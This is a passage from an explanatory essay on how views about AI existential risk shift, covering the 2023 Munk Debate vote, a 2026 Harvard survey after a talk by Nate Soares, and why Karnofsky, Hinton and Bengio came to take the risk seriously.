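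On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark made a longer version of the case to a live audience at a Munk Debate in Toronto, arguing that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The side that gains votes wins, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the sceptics. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, according to the discussion under von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

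The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is not clear how many people replied. If the replies came from a random 500 people in a much larger audience, chance alone could move the result by about four points. At the start, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. Many could have done so despite the small net swing, because voters who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. The yes-or-no vote also did not measure probability, so a person whose estimate fell from 30% to 5% might still think that AI posed a threat.

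Von Wendt, who sided firmly with Bengio and Tegmark, thought Mitchell's outright dismissal of the risk made LeCun look like the moderate on stage. He also thought the sceptics used familiar ideas, such as that people have always feared new technology, while their opponents had to explain unfamiliar ones. He called this highly speculative. One reader preferred the sceptics' arguments but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points the reader already knew and agreed with.

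People worried about AI extinction had more success persuading others at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

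| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, perhaps because the others had already heard the arguments. Two people accounted for the fall among the self-described experts. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was three times that of AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Most of the audience were not sceptics, so the result is weak evidence about how to persuade sceptics.

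Kestin and Soares admit that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even in an anonymous poll. They had no comparison group, and they reported no later survey, so the rise might have faded within a week. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though the survey's questions and results are simple enough for readers to judge.

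These samples can show that brief exposure to the case for extinction risk changes most people's views little or not at all, and they suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who know the subject. They cannot show which framing works best on sceptics, because only AI Impacts compared many arguments by how much they changed people's estimates, and its participants were not especially sceptical to begin with.

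### Sceptics who changed their minds

Some well-known doubters came to take the risk seriously and explained why. Karnofsky, who had criticised SIAI in 2012, was running Open Philanthropy by September 2016, when he published an essay about three issues on which he had changed his mind, including the danger from advanced AI. He wrote that his most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons they did not bother to explain, and that one of these was the difference between tools and agents.

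He gave up that guess as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's book and heard reports of a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he had been wrong to read the experts' silence as informed dismissal. He changed his mind more because he lost his main reason for discounting the old arguments for the danger than because he met a new one. This fits a result from the 2023 project, in which both sides said that a change of mind among their peers would be strong evidence for them.

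Hinton gave different reasons in interviews after he left Google. He had long said it would be many years before a computer could explain why a joke was funny, and then Google's language model PaLM explained one he had made up. He also pointed out that the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with some 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person has. He thought this might mean that such systems had a better way of learning than the brain does. This possibility, and the ability of identical copies of a model to share what they learn, convinced him that machines could overtake people much sooner than he had thought.

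Bengio told the Munk audience that he too had believed superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. In a comment under von Wendt's post, he wrote that he had been reading a few papers on AI safety for about a decade but had only recently begun to write about it. He had also defended part of Russell's argument in 2019. He had therefore been familiar with the theory for years before a few months with working systems made the problem seem urgent to him.

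Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing demonstrations of what AI could do. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 also said demonstrations would move them, but they asked for evidence of dangerous behaviour. People can also be mistaken about why they changed their minds, and converts are a biased sample because people who saw the same evidence and kept their opinion had no change to announce. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He had also seen GPT-4, but at the Munk Debate he still put the risk from AI at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity.
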